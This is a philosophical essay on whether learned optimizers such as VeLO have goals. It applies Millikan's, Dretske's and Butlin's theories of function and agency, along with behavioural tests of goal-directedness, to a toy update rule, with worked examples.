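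A function and a goal can also be different effects that merely occur together. Okasha discusses Wright's example of plankton, which move up and down in the water each day as the light changes. Wright took the goal of this behavior to be a constant level of light, but Okasha thinks its function is probably something that goes along with light levels, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, Metz and colleagues scored their optimizer on validation loss but gave it only training gradients. Its function would be to achieve a low validation loss, but if its goal has to be something that guides its updates, a low training loss is the better candidate.

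### The same rule with a different history

In the case philosophers call Swampman, after a version by Donald Davidson, molecules collide at random and happen to form an exact double of a living person. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the double's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, because the double has no ancestors and nothing with a function produced it. Many people think this refutes the theory. Millikan replies that the double has only the marks of purpose, as fool's gold has only the look of gold. Her definition concerns what underlies those marks in the actual world, where nothing nearly as complex as a person has ever formed by accident.

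Identical update rules can plausibly have different origins. One of the rules that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained turned out to be momentum, with nearly the settings a person would calculate. For the toy rule, suppose that a search produces x ← x − 0.357g, an engineer uses calculus to derive the same rule as the one with the lowest mean loss, and a random number generator happens to produce 0.357 as well. The three rules make the same updates on every task, and each diverges when a = 6. On Millikan's theory, the first two rules have the function of lowering the mean loss, and the random rule has no function.

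The engineer's rule is a problem for anyone who thinks that learning adds a goal, because it has the same function as the rule the search found but involved no meta-training. If the engineer had been aiming at something else, such as the loss after two steps, the two functions would differ, but because of what people wanted and not because one rule was learned. So even someone who equates goals with historical functions can accept much of the deflationary view.

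Whether the search's rule can have a goal that the random rule lacks depends on what goals are for. If a goal is supposed to help predict what a system will do, it cannot, because the two rules behave identically. If a goal is supposed to explain why a system exists, it can, because low losses explain why the search arrived at 0.357 but do not explain the random number. Selected-effects theories explain well why something exists, but people who ask whether an optimizer pursues an objective usually want to know what it will do next.

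Suppose people try the random rule, find that it works, and copy it for that reason. By Millikan's definition, the copies have a function that the original lacked, even though they contain exactly the same numbers. This is reasonable for functions. As Millikan says, driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, but if people carve copies of it because it rows well, the copies are oars. It is much harder to believe that the copies pursue something the driftwood did not.

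## Can a history of learning give an update rule a goal?

A history of selection isn't enough to give something a goal. The heart, for example, was selected for its function but doesn't pursue anything. Some philosophers think that a history of learning from the results of one's own behavior is enough. If they are right, VeLO could have a goal that Adam lacks, even though nobody has found that goal represented inside it.

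### Dretske's three conditions

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behavior governed by thought, and that only learning can give thought this role. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions. An output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it and

1. R correlates with some feature E of the environment,
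2. the system learns to produce B when it is in R, and
3. it learns this partly because R correlates with E.

Suppose red pellets put a bird's visual system into a certain state. The bird pecks at one while exploring, finds it tasty, and comes to peck whenever that state occurs. The habit forms because the state occurs when the bird sees red pellets. If it had occurred when the bird saw gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and this helps explain the pecking.

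Dretske also distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes, which explain why a trigger has the effect it does. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are structuring causes. For the toy rule at x = 1 on the steep task, the gradient of 3 triggers a change of −1.07. Meta-training is the structuring cause because it explains why that gradient leads to that change.

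The toy rule meets all three conditions. Its state R is the gradient it receives, which correlates with the slope of the loss, and its output B is a step in the opposite direction. Meta-training makes θ positive because of this correlation. If the gradients were random numbers averaging zero and unrelated to the slope, the search would settle on θ = 0, because any other value would only add random movement.

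But the conditions are easy to meet. Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training compares its answer for each image with the correct label and adjusts its weights. Patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas come to cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, even though it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

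Daniel Dennett objected to a different part of the theory, asking why the link between state and behavior has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise be agents, since they have a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. So would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own. He suggests that agents also need some independence from what their designers knew, then grants Dretske the learning requirement to concentrate on AlexNet. Butlin therefore mostly assumes the requirement that would separate VeLO from Adam.

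### Butlin's instrumental view

According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behavior, which means producing an output because of what it contributes later. AlexNet's answer for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. By contrast, the moves made by DQN, a system that reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015, change the next screen. For feedback, DQN receives only the change in the game score, not the correct move.

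DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error term:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a key earns no points but opens a door worth 10, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each adjustment corrects half the error. When the system first opens the door, the error is 10, and its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. It now chooses the key over something that earns one point and leads to no further reward.

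Butlin generalizes from this contrast. On his instrumental view, something is an agent exactly when it satisfies two clauses:

(i) At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and they do so because of a process that involves learning.

(ii) That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Its function is to promote one particular kind of feedback over whole episodes, and information about how outputs change later inputs influences it.

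An episode might be one game, with its score as the feedback. In Butlin's sense, all agents and only agents have goals. A forum post, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, starts from a similar intuition, that systems seem like agents when they take intermediate steps they do not value for their own sake.

The learning process itself must have this sensitivity. Butlin denies that a robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze is an agent, because it behaves instrumentally but has learned nothing. He also denies that a network that learns to copy recordings of DQN is an agent. It would make the same moves as DQN, but its training would only compare each move with the recorded one.

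| System | How it works | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learns the correct label for each image | No | Its outputs do not affect later inputs |
| DQN | Learns the long-term value of each action | Yes | Credit for rewards passes back to earlier actions |
| R-Max | Learns what each action leads to, then searches several steps ahead | Yes | It chooses actions for their later rewards |
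| Monte Carlo control | Averages the total reward that followed each action in each state | Yes | The consequences of an action affect those totals |
| Planner | Finds a good policy using a model that the programmer supplies | No | It does not learn |
| Bandit solver | Learns which of several options pays best | Generally not | Its choices do not change its situation |
| Frozen system | Keeps a policy from earlier reinforcement learning | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of process |

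The last verdict matters most for VeLO, because its θ is frozen. Butlin considers defining agents as things that can learn, which would mean that freezing a system ends its agency. He prefers to define actions by their causes, partly because a system's history can then set the standard for whether its behavior succeeds or fails. He adds that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do.

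### An optimizer as a policy

Butlin does not discuss learned optimizers. To apply his view to them, one has to describe optimization as interaction with an environment, which Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, had already done. They treat the update rule as a policy in reinforcement learning. The state is the current point together with the current and past gradients and losses. The action is the step Δx, and the new point is x + Δx. The cost of a state is the loss there, so a run costs

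L(0) + L(1) + … + L(T)

This is the sum used in the average-loss meta-objective, apart from the starting loss, which the rule can't change. VeLO's final-loss score corresponds to a game in which all the points come at the end.

The policy in Li and Malik's experiments was a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. It received gradients and changes in the loss from the last 25 steps, but not the coordinates of the current point, because a good step should not depend on them. They trained one version on 90 small logistic regression problems (a simple kind of classification), in runs of 40 steps. On 100 new problems, it beat the hand-designed methods gradient descent, momentum and conjugate gradient at almost every step. Another hand-designed method, L-BFGS, which estimates curvature, reached slightly lower losses in the end.

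An update affects later inputs because the next gradient is computed at the new point. In the toy example, a step with θ = 0.425 on the steep task takes x from 1 to about −0.28, so the next gradient is about −0.83 instead of 3. Scoring whole runs also rewards delayed benefits. This is why the toy rule selected for two steps does worse than the one-step rule after one step but better after two.

The delay is more pronounced if the two steps can have different sizes, such as 1 and then ⅓. The first step solves the flat task but sends x to −2 on the steep one, so the mean loss rises from 1 to 3. The second step brings the steep task to zero and leaves the flat one there. A search that scores only the final loss can select this pair, although the reverse order does just as well. A search that scored only the first step would reject a first step of size 1, which, like picking up the key, is worth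 taking only because of what follows.

VeLO therefore seems to meet both clauses. Its LSTMs respond selectively to their inputs because of meta-training, which scored runs of up to 200,000 steps by their results. The feedback it promoted was a low final loss. Applied this way, Butlin's view implies that VeLO's goal is a low final loss on the current run. The view would give a frozen learned optimizer its meta-objective as a goal, unlike the theories that require a represented objective or a search.

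A rule scored on a single step seems to fail, even if people later run it for thousands of steps, because no later input can affect its score. Butlin concludes much the same about language models that have learned only to predict the next word. When people use such a model to write a long text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. But its outputs had no such effect in training, so it could not learn to exploit it.

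Identical rules can get different verdicts if their histories differ. If about 81% of the toy tasks were flat, scoring a single step would also select θ ≈ 0.425. The rule would not be an agent if it came from single-step scoring, but it would be if it came from two-step runs. Butlin accepts this kind of consequence for both the network that copies DQN and Swampman.

### Is a final score enough?

VeLO's case depends on whether its learning process used information about how updates change later gradients. VeLO was trained with evolution strategies, which compare the final losses of two runs and keep no record of what happened during them. Butlin's treatment of Monte Carlo control suggests that comparing final losses might be enough. Monte Carlo control doesn't represent which state follows which action either. An action's consequences affect learning only by changing the total reward that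 follows.

The toy example shows the same indirect influence. Suppose a faulty program always computes the second gradient at the starting point, x = 1, regardless of the first step. Updates then have no effect on later gradients, and two steps of size θ have the same effect as one step of size 2θ. Evolution strategies would now select θ = 5/28, or about 0.179, instead of 0.425. The search receives only final losses in both cases, but it selects a different θ depending on whether updates affect later gradients.

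Still, Monte Carlo control uses more information than evolution strategies. It keeps a separate average for every action in every state, so it can credit a particular move, whereas evolution strategies credit θ as a whole. Butlin also describes the process in stronger terms when he turns from agency to goals. He says the system stores information about how inputs relate to later feedback and uses it to determine how to change. VeLO's search did not store such information.

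Meta-training is also arguably a bandit problem. In each trial, the search picks a θ, trains a fresh model with it and gets a score, and this has no effect on the next trial's task. Updates affect later inputs only within a run, and the search uses only the run's final score. But evolution strategies, which also use only a final score, can train a game-playing policy. If that policy and DQN both learned to pick up the key because this led to more points, it would be strange to call only DQN an agent. This favors the looser reading, on which a final score is enough, but that reading makes clause (ii) quite easy to meet.

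Searches that calculate the slope of the score through a whole run have a stronger claim to giving an update rule a goal. In the toy example, the chain rule multiplies the effect of the first update by (1 − θa), the factor by which a change in x after the first step carries over to the second. The calculation therefore uses the kind of information that Butlin requires. Garson's theory ranks the methods in the opposite order because it requires competing variants.

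Guided policy search, the method Li and Malik (2017) use in *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets*, meets even the stronger requirement. It works in rounds. Each round uses recorded runs to fit a simple model of how the current state and step determine the next state. It then calculates a better policy from this model and trains a neural network to reproduce that policy. In this last stage the network learns by copying, as Butlin's mimic does, but the policy it copies is part of the same learning process and changes from round to round to lower the total loss. The optimizer of Huang and colleagues began closer to a pure mimic, since its score at first rewarded only agreement with AdamW or Muon. As the weight on task loss grew, it might have gradually become an agent in Butlin's sense.

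### Is an update rule a whole system?

Butlin attributes goals to whole systems and functions to their parts, because it is the whole system that interacts with an environment over an episode. An update rule can be described as either a part or a whole system. It is one component of a training program, along with the model, the data and the code for the loss, but Li and Malik describe it as the agent and everything else as the environment.

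DQN can also be described as either a component or a whole system, since its network is part of a larger program. People treat DQN as a whole system because they draw its boundary where observations come in and moves go out. VeLO is a whole system too if they draw its boundary where gradients come in and updates go out. The comparison with a heart therefore doesn't settle the matter.

It is less clear how many systems there are, because VeLO runs a copy of its tiny network for every weight in the model. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that systems become more agentive partly through better mechanisms for keeping their representations consistent and their behavior unified in purpose. Simple update rules have no such mechanism. Suppose the loss is ½(x + y − 1)², the weights x and y both start at 0, and a separate copy of gradient descent with step size 1 updates each. Both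 gradients are −1, so each copy adds 1 to its weight. Either step alone would have brought the loss to zero, but together they overshoot, and the loss stays at 0.5.

VeLO's copies can coordinate to some extent, because each LSTM scales the steps for a whole tensor and a pooling operation shares information among the tensors. Meta-training also scored all the copies by their combined result. So if VeLO has a goal on Butlin's view, the goal belongs to the whole collection, not to any single copy.

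### Adam after a learning-rate sweep

The most serious problem for this application of Butlin's view is that if it gives VeLO a goal, it should also give one to Adam whenever somebody tunes Adam. People often choose Adam's learning rate with a sweep, in which they try several values, run each to the end and keep the one with the lowest final loss. As with VeLO, the updates in these runs change later gradients, and the sweep scores whole runs.

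The toy example makes this hard to avoid, because its θ is a learning rate. A sweep from 0.1 to 1.0 in increments of 0.1, using two-step runs, selects 0.4 and gives a mean final loss of 0.034. Meta-training selects 0.425 and gives 0.032. It would be arbitrary to say that only the meta-trained learning rate has a goal.

Li and Malik describe tuning as a search over instances of one algorithm, whereas their method can search over all possible optimization algorithms. They also point out that tuning requires trials for every new problem, while a learned optimizer adjusts its step sizes during the run. Both differences matter in practice, but neither appears in Butlin's two clauses.

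A defender could deny that a sweep is learning. Butlin counts AlexNet's training as learning because AlexNet changes systematically, from within, in response to feedback, and because people designed it to change this way. A sweep, which tries the numbers on a list, hardly fits that description. The teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarize a 2024 version of Butlin's criterion, in which a sensitive system "modifies itself" to make outputs that serve its goals more likely. According to the slides, this excludes lucky one-off changes and behavior that comes entirely from the designers' knowledge.

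This reply works for the simplest sweeps, but many tuning programs fit a statistical model to earlier trials and use it to choose the next setting, so they do respond systematically to feedback. A central machine changed VeLO's θ, and the developers sometimes intervened by hand, so VeLO did not modify itself in any obvious sense. If we can count that machinery as part of VeLO, we can also count the tuning program as part of Adam.

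A better reply is that agency comes in degrees. A sweep sets one of Adam's hyperparameters, and people designed the rest of the rule. Meta-training set all the weights in VeLO's networks, although people chose the architecture and inputs. Since Butlin thinks systems become agents as learning explains more of their outputs, he could say that tuned Adam is barely an agent and VeLO is much more of one. But that would make the learned rule that turned out to be momentum more of an agent than ordinary momentum tuned to the same settings, even though the two make practically the same updates.

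Whether these consequences refute the definition depends on how willing one is to count very simple systems as agents. Suppose an installer tries several settings on a thermostat, runs each for a full day, and keeps the one that holds the house closest to 20 degrees. Switching the heater on changes later temperature readings, which count toward that day's score. If trying settings this way counts as learning, and a score at the end of each run is enough feedback, this thermostat is an agent. The learning requirement was partly meant to exclude thermostats, so this is a good reason to tighten the definition.

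| How the rule got its settings | If a final score is enough | If the process must store information about consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a single step | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Learning-rate sweep over whole runs | Agent to a slight degree, if a sweep is learning | Not an agent |
| Evolution strategies over whole runs (VeLO) | Agent | Not an agent |
| Slope calculated through whole runs | Agent | Arguable |
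| Guided policy search (Li and Malik) | Agent | Agent |

Tightening clause (ii) rules out the thermostat and the simple sweep, but it also rules out VeLO. The objection therefore undermines using Butlin's view to argue that VeLO has a goal that a tuned Adam completely lacks. It doesn't refute the view itself, which Butlin developed to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning.

### How much agency would this be?

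Even an optimizer that passes would be an agent only in a thin sense. Butlin says that his account of goals doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behavior to be goal-directed rather than habitual. Goals in his sense are standards of success that come from a system's history. The toy rule selected for two steps fails by such a standard when it makes the loss grow on a task with a = 6. That failure follows from θ and the curvature, and the standard doesn't help predict it.

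Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes minimal agency from a more demanding kind. He argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably count as acting for reasons. R-Max does this, but no known learned optimizer does. Guided policy search uses a model of how steps change the state, but only during meta-training. The trained network computes each step directly from gradients and loss changes.

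Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a stricter standard for acting for reasons, which a system meets if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. He thinks that forward search amounts only to goal-directed control, in which a system combines the value of outcomes with information about which actions lead to them. Known learned optimizers are much closer to habitual control, in which a system learns which actions tend to work in which situations without representing the outcomes.

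Dung also replaces the yes-or-no question about agency with five dimensions, and holds that it does not always make sense to ask which of two systems has more agency overall. His dimensions apply to optimizers roughly as follows.

| Dimension | What it requires | VeLO | Adam with a tuned learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Attributing a goal helps people predict, understand or control the behavior | Open | Open |
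| Autonomy | The system starts its own behavior and relies on learning | Low, since users start each run, but its weights came from learning | Very low |
| Efficacy | The system's goal-directed behavior affects its surroundings without human help | Low, since it acts only on a model inside a computer | Low |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Minimal at most | A trace at most |
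| Intentionality | The system acts for reasons | None known | None |

Dung follows Butlin in requiring learning for planning, so the sweep causes the same problem for his account of planning. But he treats goal-directedness separately, which handles the single-step case better. The toy rules with θ = 0.357 and θ = 0.425 may differ in planning because of their histories, but both lower the loss on their training tasks in much the same way, so we can judge their goal-directedness without knowing how anyone chose the values of θ.

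Dung considers a system goal-directed in this minimal sense only if it aims for some state in many different kinds of situation and maintains that state when something disturbs it. He counts a chess program but not a pocket calculator, because the calculator doesn't continuously seek or maintain any state. Whether an update rule qualifies depends on what it does when someone changes its starting point, its task or its gradients.

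## Does a learned update rule pass behavioural tests for goals?

Several well-known tests for goals involve disturbing a system or changing its surroundings and checking whether it still heads for the same outcome, regardless of what is inside the system or how it came about. Update rules are easy to test this way because an experimenter can repeat a training run with one thing changed. But plain gradient descent passes several of these tests, and a test can show what meta-training added only if hand-designed rules fail it.

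### Steering by the error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) ties purpose to feedback. It calls behavior teleological when negative feedback controls it, meaning that the remaining distance to some final state is a signal that corrects the movement. A torpedo that steers toward its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, and a gun does not either, although people fire it for a purpose.

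Gradient descent passes this test. In the toy example, the gradient ax is proportional to the distance from the minimum, and so is the step the rule takes back towards it. Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe how such a rule can fail. A machine that overshoots its target gets a stronger signal to turn back, so it overshoots further on the other side and swings more and more widely. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing increasingly as they carry a glass of water to their mouths. The toy rule with θ = 0.357 fails in the same way on a task with a = 6.

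The paper also distinguishes predictive from non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows a source to wherever it is now, while a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. Gradient descent resembles the amoeba, but momentum is a little closer to the cat, even though it involves no learning. Suppose the minimum of a loss with a = 1 moves by 0.1 at every step. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 eventually trails it by 0.2. Momentum with β = 0.9 and the same step size trails by only 0.02, because its running sum of gradients builds up to match the speed of the minimum.

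Responding to feedback is also poor evidence that a learned update rule pursues the meta-objective. The feedback test requires a signal from the goal while the behavior is under way, but the final loss of a run does not exist until the run ends. The gradient carries information about the current loss, so by this test the natural goal of both learned and hand-designed rules is a low inner loss. Some learned rules also have parts that fail the test, such as the timers Maheswaranathan and colleagues found, which keep running when the gradient is zero.

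### Recovering from a push

The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel emphasized two other signs of a goal, plasticity (reaching the same end from many starting points) and persistence (getting back on course after a disturbance). The toy rule shows both on its training tasks. On the flat task, five steps take x from 1 to 0.11. If someone then moves x to −4, five more steps bring it to −0.44, and it keeps approaching zero. The proxy rule "subtract 1 from x" shows neither plasticity nor persistence.

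Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by similar signs. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of configurations, its basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances. The essay's first example is a short program that uses gradient descent to find the square root of 2, lowering (x² − 2)² with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, it will still find the answer, whereas most software crashes or gives a wrong result after such interference.

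Contrary to the essay's claim, not every starting number leads to the square root of 2. Each step multiplies x by 1.008 − 0.004x², so a start at 0 never moves, a start at 20 ends at minus the square root of 2, which is also a minimum, and a start at 23 diverges. This agrees with Flint's more general remark that every basin has an edge, where a basin is the set of starting numbers that lead to a given minimum.

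A ball rolling in a valley is an optimizing system too. So is a tree, which Flint distinguishes from a goal-directed agent, so meeting the definition does not establish that a system has a goal. The essay suggests ways to compare optimizing systems. One is robustness. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier, so the system tolerates more disturbances with the robot than without it. Another is how easily a small change gives the system a new target. Rewriting a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the ball somewhere else, but no such change will make an ordinary ball roll to a different place.

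Gradient descent does well on the second comparison, because replacing the loss gives it a new target. The same is true of learned optimizers, at least for losses like those used in meta-training. They can be less robust than hand-designed rules, however. Metz and colleagues report that the loss immediately jumps when VeLO takes over a model that another optimizer has partly trained.

### Agents and devices

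On Daniel Dennett's view, people can properly attribute a goal to a system to the extent that this helps them predict what it does. They take the intentional stance when they predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, they predict from physical laws, and in the design stance, from how the system's makers meant it to work.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of a system. A device follows some fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent takes the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each description makes the observed behavior more or less probable, and if both start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

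P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did. The agent description also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because few devices would have reached such an awkward place. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device description fit much better.

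Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the boundary between device and agent, since "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". Gradient descent seems to belong there too, because subtracting a multiple of the gradient is about as simple to describe as moving toward a lower loss. Their other example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go. The network chooses strong moves without any search. It is simpler to describe as an agent with the goal of winning than as a device, which requires a huge list of weights.

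VeLO looks more like AlphaGo's network than like a thermostat, which is the best argument this kind of test offers that learning adds a goal. But a short description is useful only if it predicts something, and an observer cannot use "VeLO wants a low final loss" to predict its next update. An ideal agent would jump straight to the best weights, and VeLO does not. Even the toy rule moves x by −0.357 on its first step on the flat task, where the best move is −1. The proxy rule ignores the gradient but makes the best move in every training run, so a test that rewards optimal actions would favor it.

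A long list of weights can also hide simple behavior. One of the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained had learned only momentum. Someone who saw just its weights might prefer the agent description, but anyone who found the one-line formula would prefer the mechanical description, as with the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues also leave the design stance out of their comparison. For VeLO, it is a serious alternative to the agent description, because "Google's engineers selected it for low final loss" is just as short and makes the same predictions wherever the rule works as intended.

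Some researchers accept that such descriptions are optional. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies "as-if" agency, in which one can treat even a thermostat as if it had goals and beliefs, whether or not it has them. It notes that a system need only meet rather weak formal conditions to be interpreted as updating its beliefs consistently. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart in the way Orseau and colleagues assume.

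### When actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, think that earlier tests depend too much on what a system actually does. A rock can be perfectly suited to stopping the water in a pipe, but only because it happens to be the right size. They propose defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition the rock is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

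The paper's main example is a mouse on ice. It chooses left or right, moves that way with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew about the change would choose left.

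One can give an update rule the same test by reversing the sign of every update before the program applies it. The frozen toy rule still outputs −0.357 times the gradient, but the reversed update pushes x away from the minimum, and the loss rises. Gradient descent and Adam fail in the same way. If meta-training resumed with the signs reversed, however, it would select θ = −0.357, so the rule and its meta-training together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about a thermostat whose heater now cools instead of heating. The thermostat alone does not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They also say that a frozen reinforcement-learning policy is generally not an agent, while the process that trains it is. Butlin, by contrast, counts the frozen policy as an agent.

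Including the creation process doesn't help learned rules in particular. Adam together with its designers also passes, since they would have reversed its sign. Gradient descent can pass even without designers if the system is the whole training program and its "actions" are the final weights, because the program adapts to changes in what those weights do. Suppose the loss is ½(x − 1)², so training ends at x = 1. If someone changes the model so that x enters with the opposite sign, the loss becomes ½(−x − 1)², the program computes new gradients, and training ends at x = −1.

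VeLO might do better than Adam on the first version of the test. It receives the loss trend and has a memory, so it could in principle detect that its updates are increasing the loss and reverse them. That would be a difference from Adam, though a person could also write such a rule by hand, for example one that flips the sign of the updates after ten steps of rising loss.

### A loss that falls at the end

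Behavior that we would expect from the meta-objective but not from the inner loss would be better evidence of what learning added. VeLO, which was selected for low loss at the end of a run, may provide such evidence. In runs of different lengths, Metz and colleagues saw the loss drop sharply just before the end point VeLO had been given. They warn that the loss may stay flat or rise during part of training.

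The timing of the drop matters more than the drop itself. Two runs can have the same model, data and loss function but different announced lengths. A rule that pursued a low final loss would have a reason to treat these runs differently, because the time left affects which steps are worth taking, while a rule that only tried to lower the loss as fast as possible at each step would not.

But a rule that only counts steps can produce the same pattern. Suppose the loss is ½x² and every gradient has random noise with a variance of 1 added to it. With a step size of 0.5, x keeps jittering around the minimum, and the average loss levels off at about 0.167. If the last ten steps instead use step sizes of 1/4, 1/5 and so on down to 1/13, the average loss falls to 0.038. A programmer can put those ten steps at the end of a run of any announced length, and the drop will move with them. (This example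 leaves out the reason to delay the smaller steps, which is that large steps make faster progress along flat directions.) Adam with a well-chosen schedule would therefore also look as if it were pursuing the final loss.

Runs without noise could help show whether VeLO follows a fixed schedule or pursues the final loss more flexibly. With exact gradients, ten steps of size 0.5 shrink x by a factor of 1,024, while the ten decreasing steps shrink it only to 3/13 of its earlier value. Slowing down near the end therefore hurts in these runs, but a fixed schedule would do it every time. If VeLO slowed down near the end only when the gradients were noisy, the meta-objective would explain its behavior better than a learned timer would.

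### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to quantify such comparisons, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Building on an idea from Dennett, the paper defines a system as goal-directed toward a utility (a score for outcomes) to the extent that assuming the system optimizes that utility predicts its choices better than chance.

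To avoid assuming that the system is perfect, they consider every level of success it could have, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, these policies have the form

P(option) ∝ exp(β × utility of the option)

With β = 0, the policy chooses at random. A large positive β makes it nearly always choose the best option, and a large negative β the worst. The measure uses whichever β predicts the system best:

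goal-directedness = average log P(actual choice) − log(1 / number of options)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A mouse that goes toward cheese rather than away from it 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Now suppose that the loss is 5 with two updates left, and that an update rule can take one of two routes. Route A lowers the loss to 4 and then 3. Route B raises it to 6 and then lowers it to 1. The rule chooses B with probability 0.9. If the utility is minus the final loss, A is worth −3 and B is worth −1, and β = 1.10 predicts exactly these choices. The score is

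0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 = 0.37 nats

The score for average loss is 0 because both routes average 3.5, so a preference for a low average does not predict either choice. The score for immediate loss is again 0.37, even though the rule usually picks the route with the higher immediate loss. The best prediction uses β = −1.10, which describes a rule that tries to make the immediate loss high.

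MacDermott and colleagues know about this property. Their measure reflects how unlikely it is that a system performed as it did by accident, so consistently choosing the worst option also raises the score. They mention a signed version that gives negative scores to systems that do worse than random, which would give −0.37 for immediate loss.

The sign leaves some ambiguity because, with only two options, any utility that ranks B above A gives the same positive score, including a preference for temporary rises in the loss. Adding a third option helps. Suppose route C raises the loss to 6 and then returns it to 5, and the rule now chooses B with probability 0.9 and A and C with probability 0.05 each.

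| Utility | A or B, unsigned | A or B, signed | A, B or C, unsigned | A, B or C, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low final loss | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Low average loss | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Low immediate loss | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

A rule that favored any rise in the loss would choose C as often as B. This rule avoids C, so final loss now predicts its choices best, even without the sign. Experiments on VeLO would need tasks like this, where a rise sometimes leads to a lower final loss and sometimes does not. Even then, a hand-designed rule that made the same choices would get the same score, because the measure depends only on behavior and its effects.

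MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's measured goal-directedness is always zero for a utility it cannot affect. This result also applies to learned optimizers. A frozen rule cannot change the scores it received in meta-training, so its measured goal-directedness toward them is zero. For the meta-objective, the measure can be positive only if the objective is restated for the current run, as a low loss at the last step.

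The second result applies when a system's actions affect a later variable only through an intermediate one. If every possible utility function over each variable is allowed, the system must look at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate variable as toward the later one. On a given task, updates affect the final loss only through the final weights, so a rule that scores highly for final loss scores at least as highly for reaching certain final weights. Results from one task cannot show which of the two the rule pursues, but results from several tasks with different best weights could.

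The choice of variables can also make the measure trivial. If the variables are a rule's own outputs, any deterministic rule gets the top score, as if its goal were to make exactly the updates it makes. The calculation may also be infeasible for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 40 squares, while VeLO outputs a number for every weight of a model.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

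Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples involve a mouse seeking cheese. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whatever it does.

Training runs can be uninformative for similar reasons. On an easy task, any sensible optimizer reaches the minimum long before the end, so a low final loss is little evidence that the rule was pursuing low loss. MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect when they enlarged the target area on their grid in stages. For each version, they measured how goal-directed the best policy was toward that version's reward. The score fell as the target grew, because more policies could do well. Experimenters can address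 this problem by choosing harder tasks.

It is hard to decide how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, to win by some margin, or to win quickly. A learned optimizer that reaches a low final loss might have been pursuing a low final loss, a low final loss with small weights, or any final loss below some threshold. Each new condition needs a new task to test it, and one can always add another condition.

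Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues for testing a system's goals separately from its ability. The test estimates what the system is capable of, then compares its behavior with the best it could do. The toy rule can only multiply the gradient by a fixed number, and 0.357 is the best such number for one step, so the rule would get a perfect score. Gradient descent with an equally well-tuned step size would also get a perfect score.

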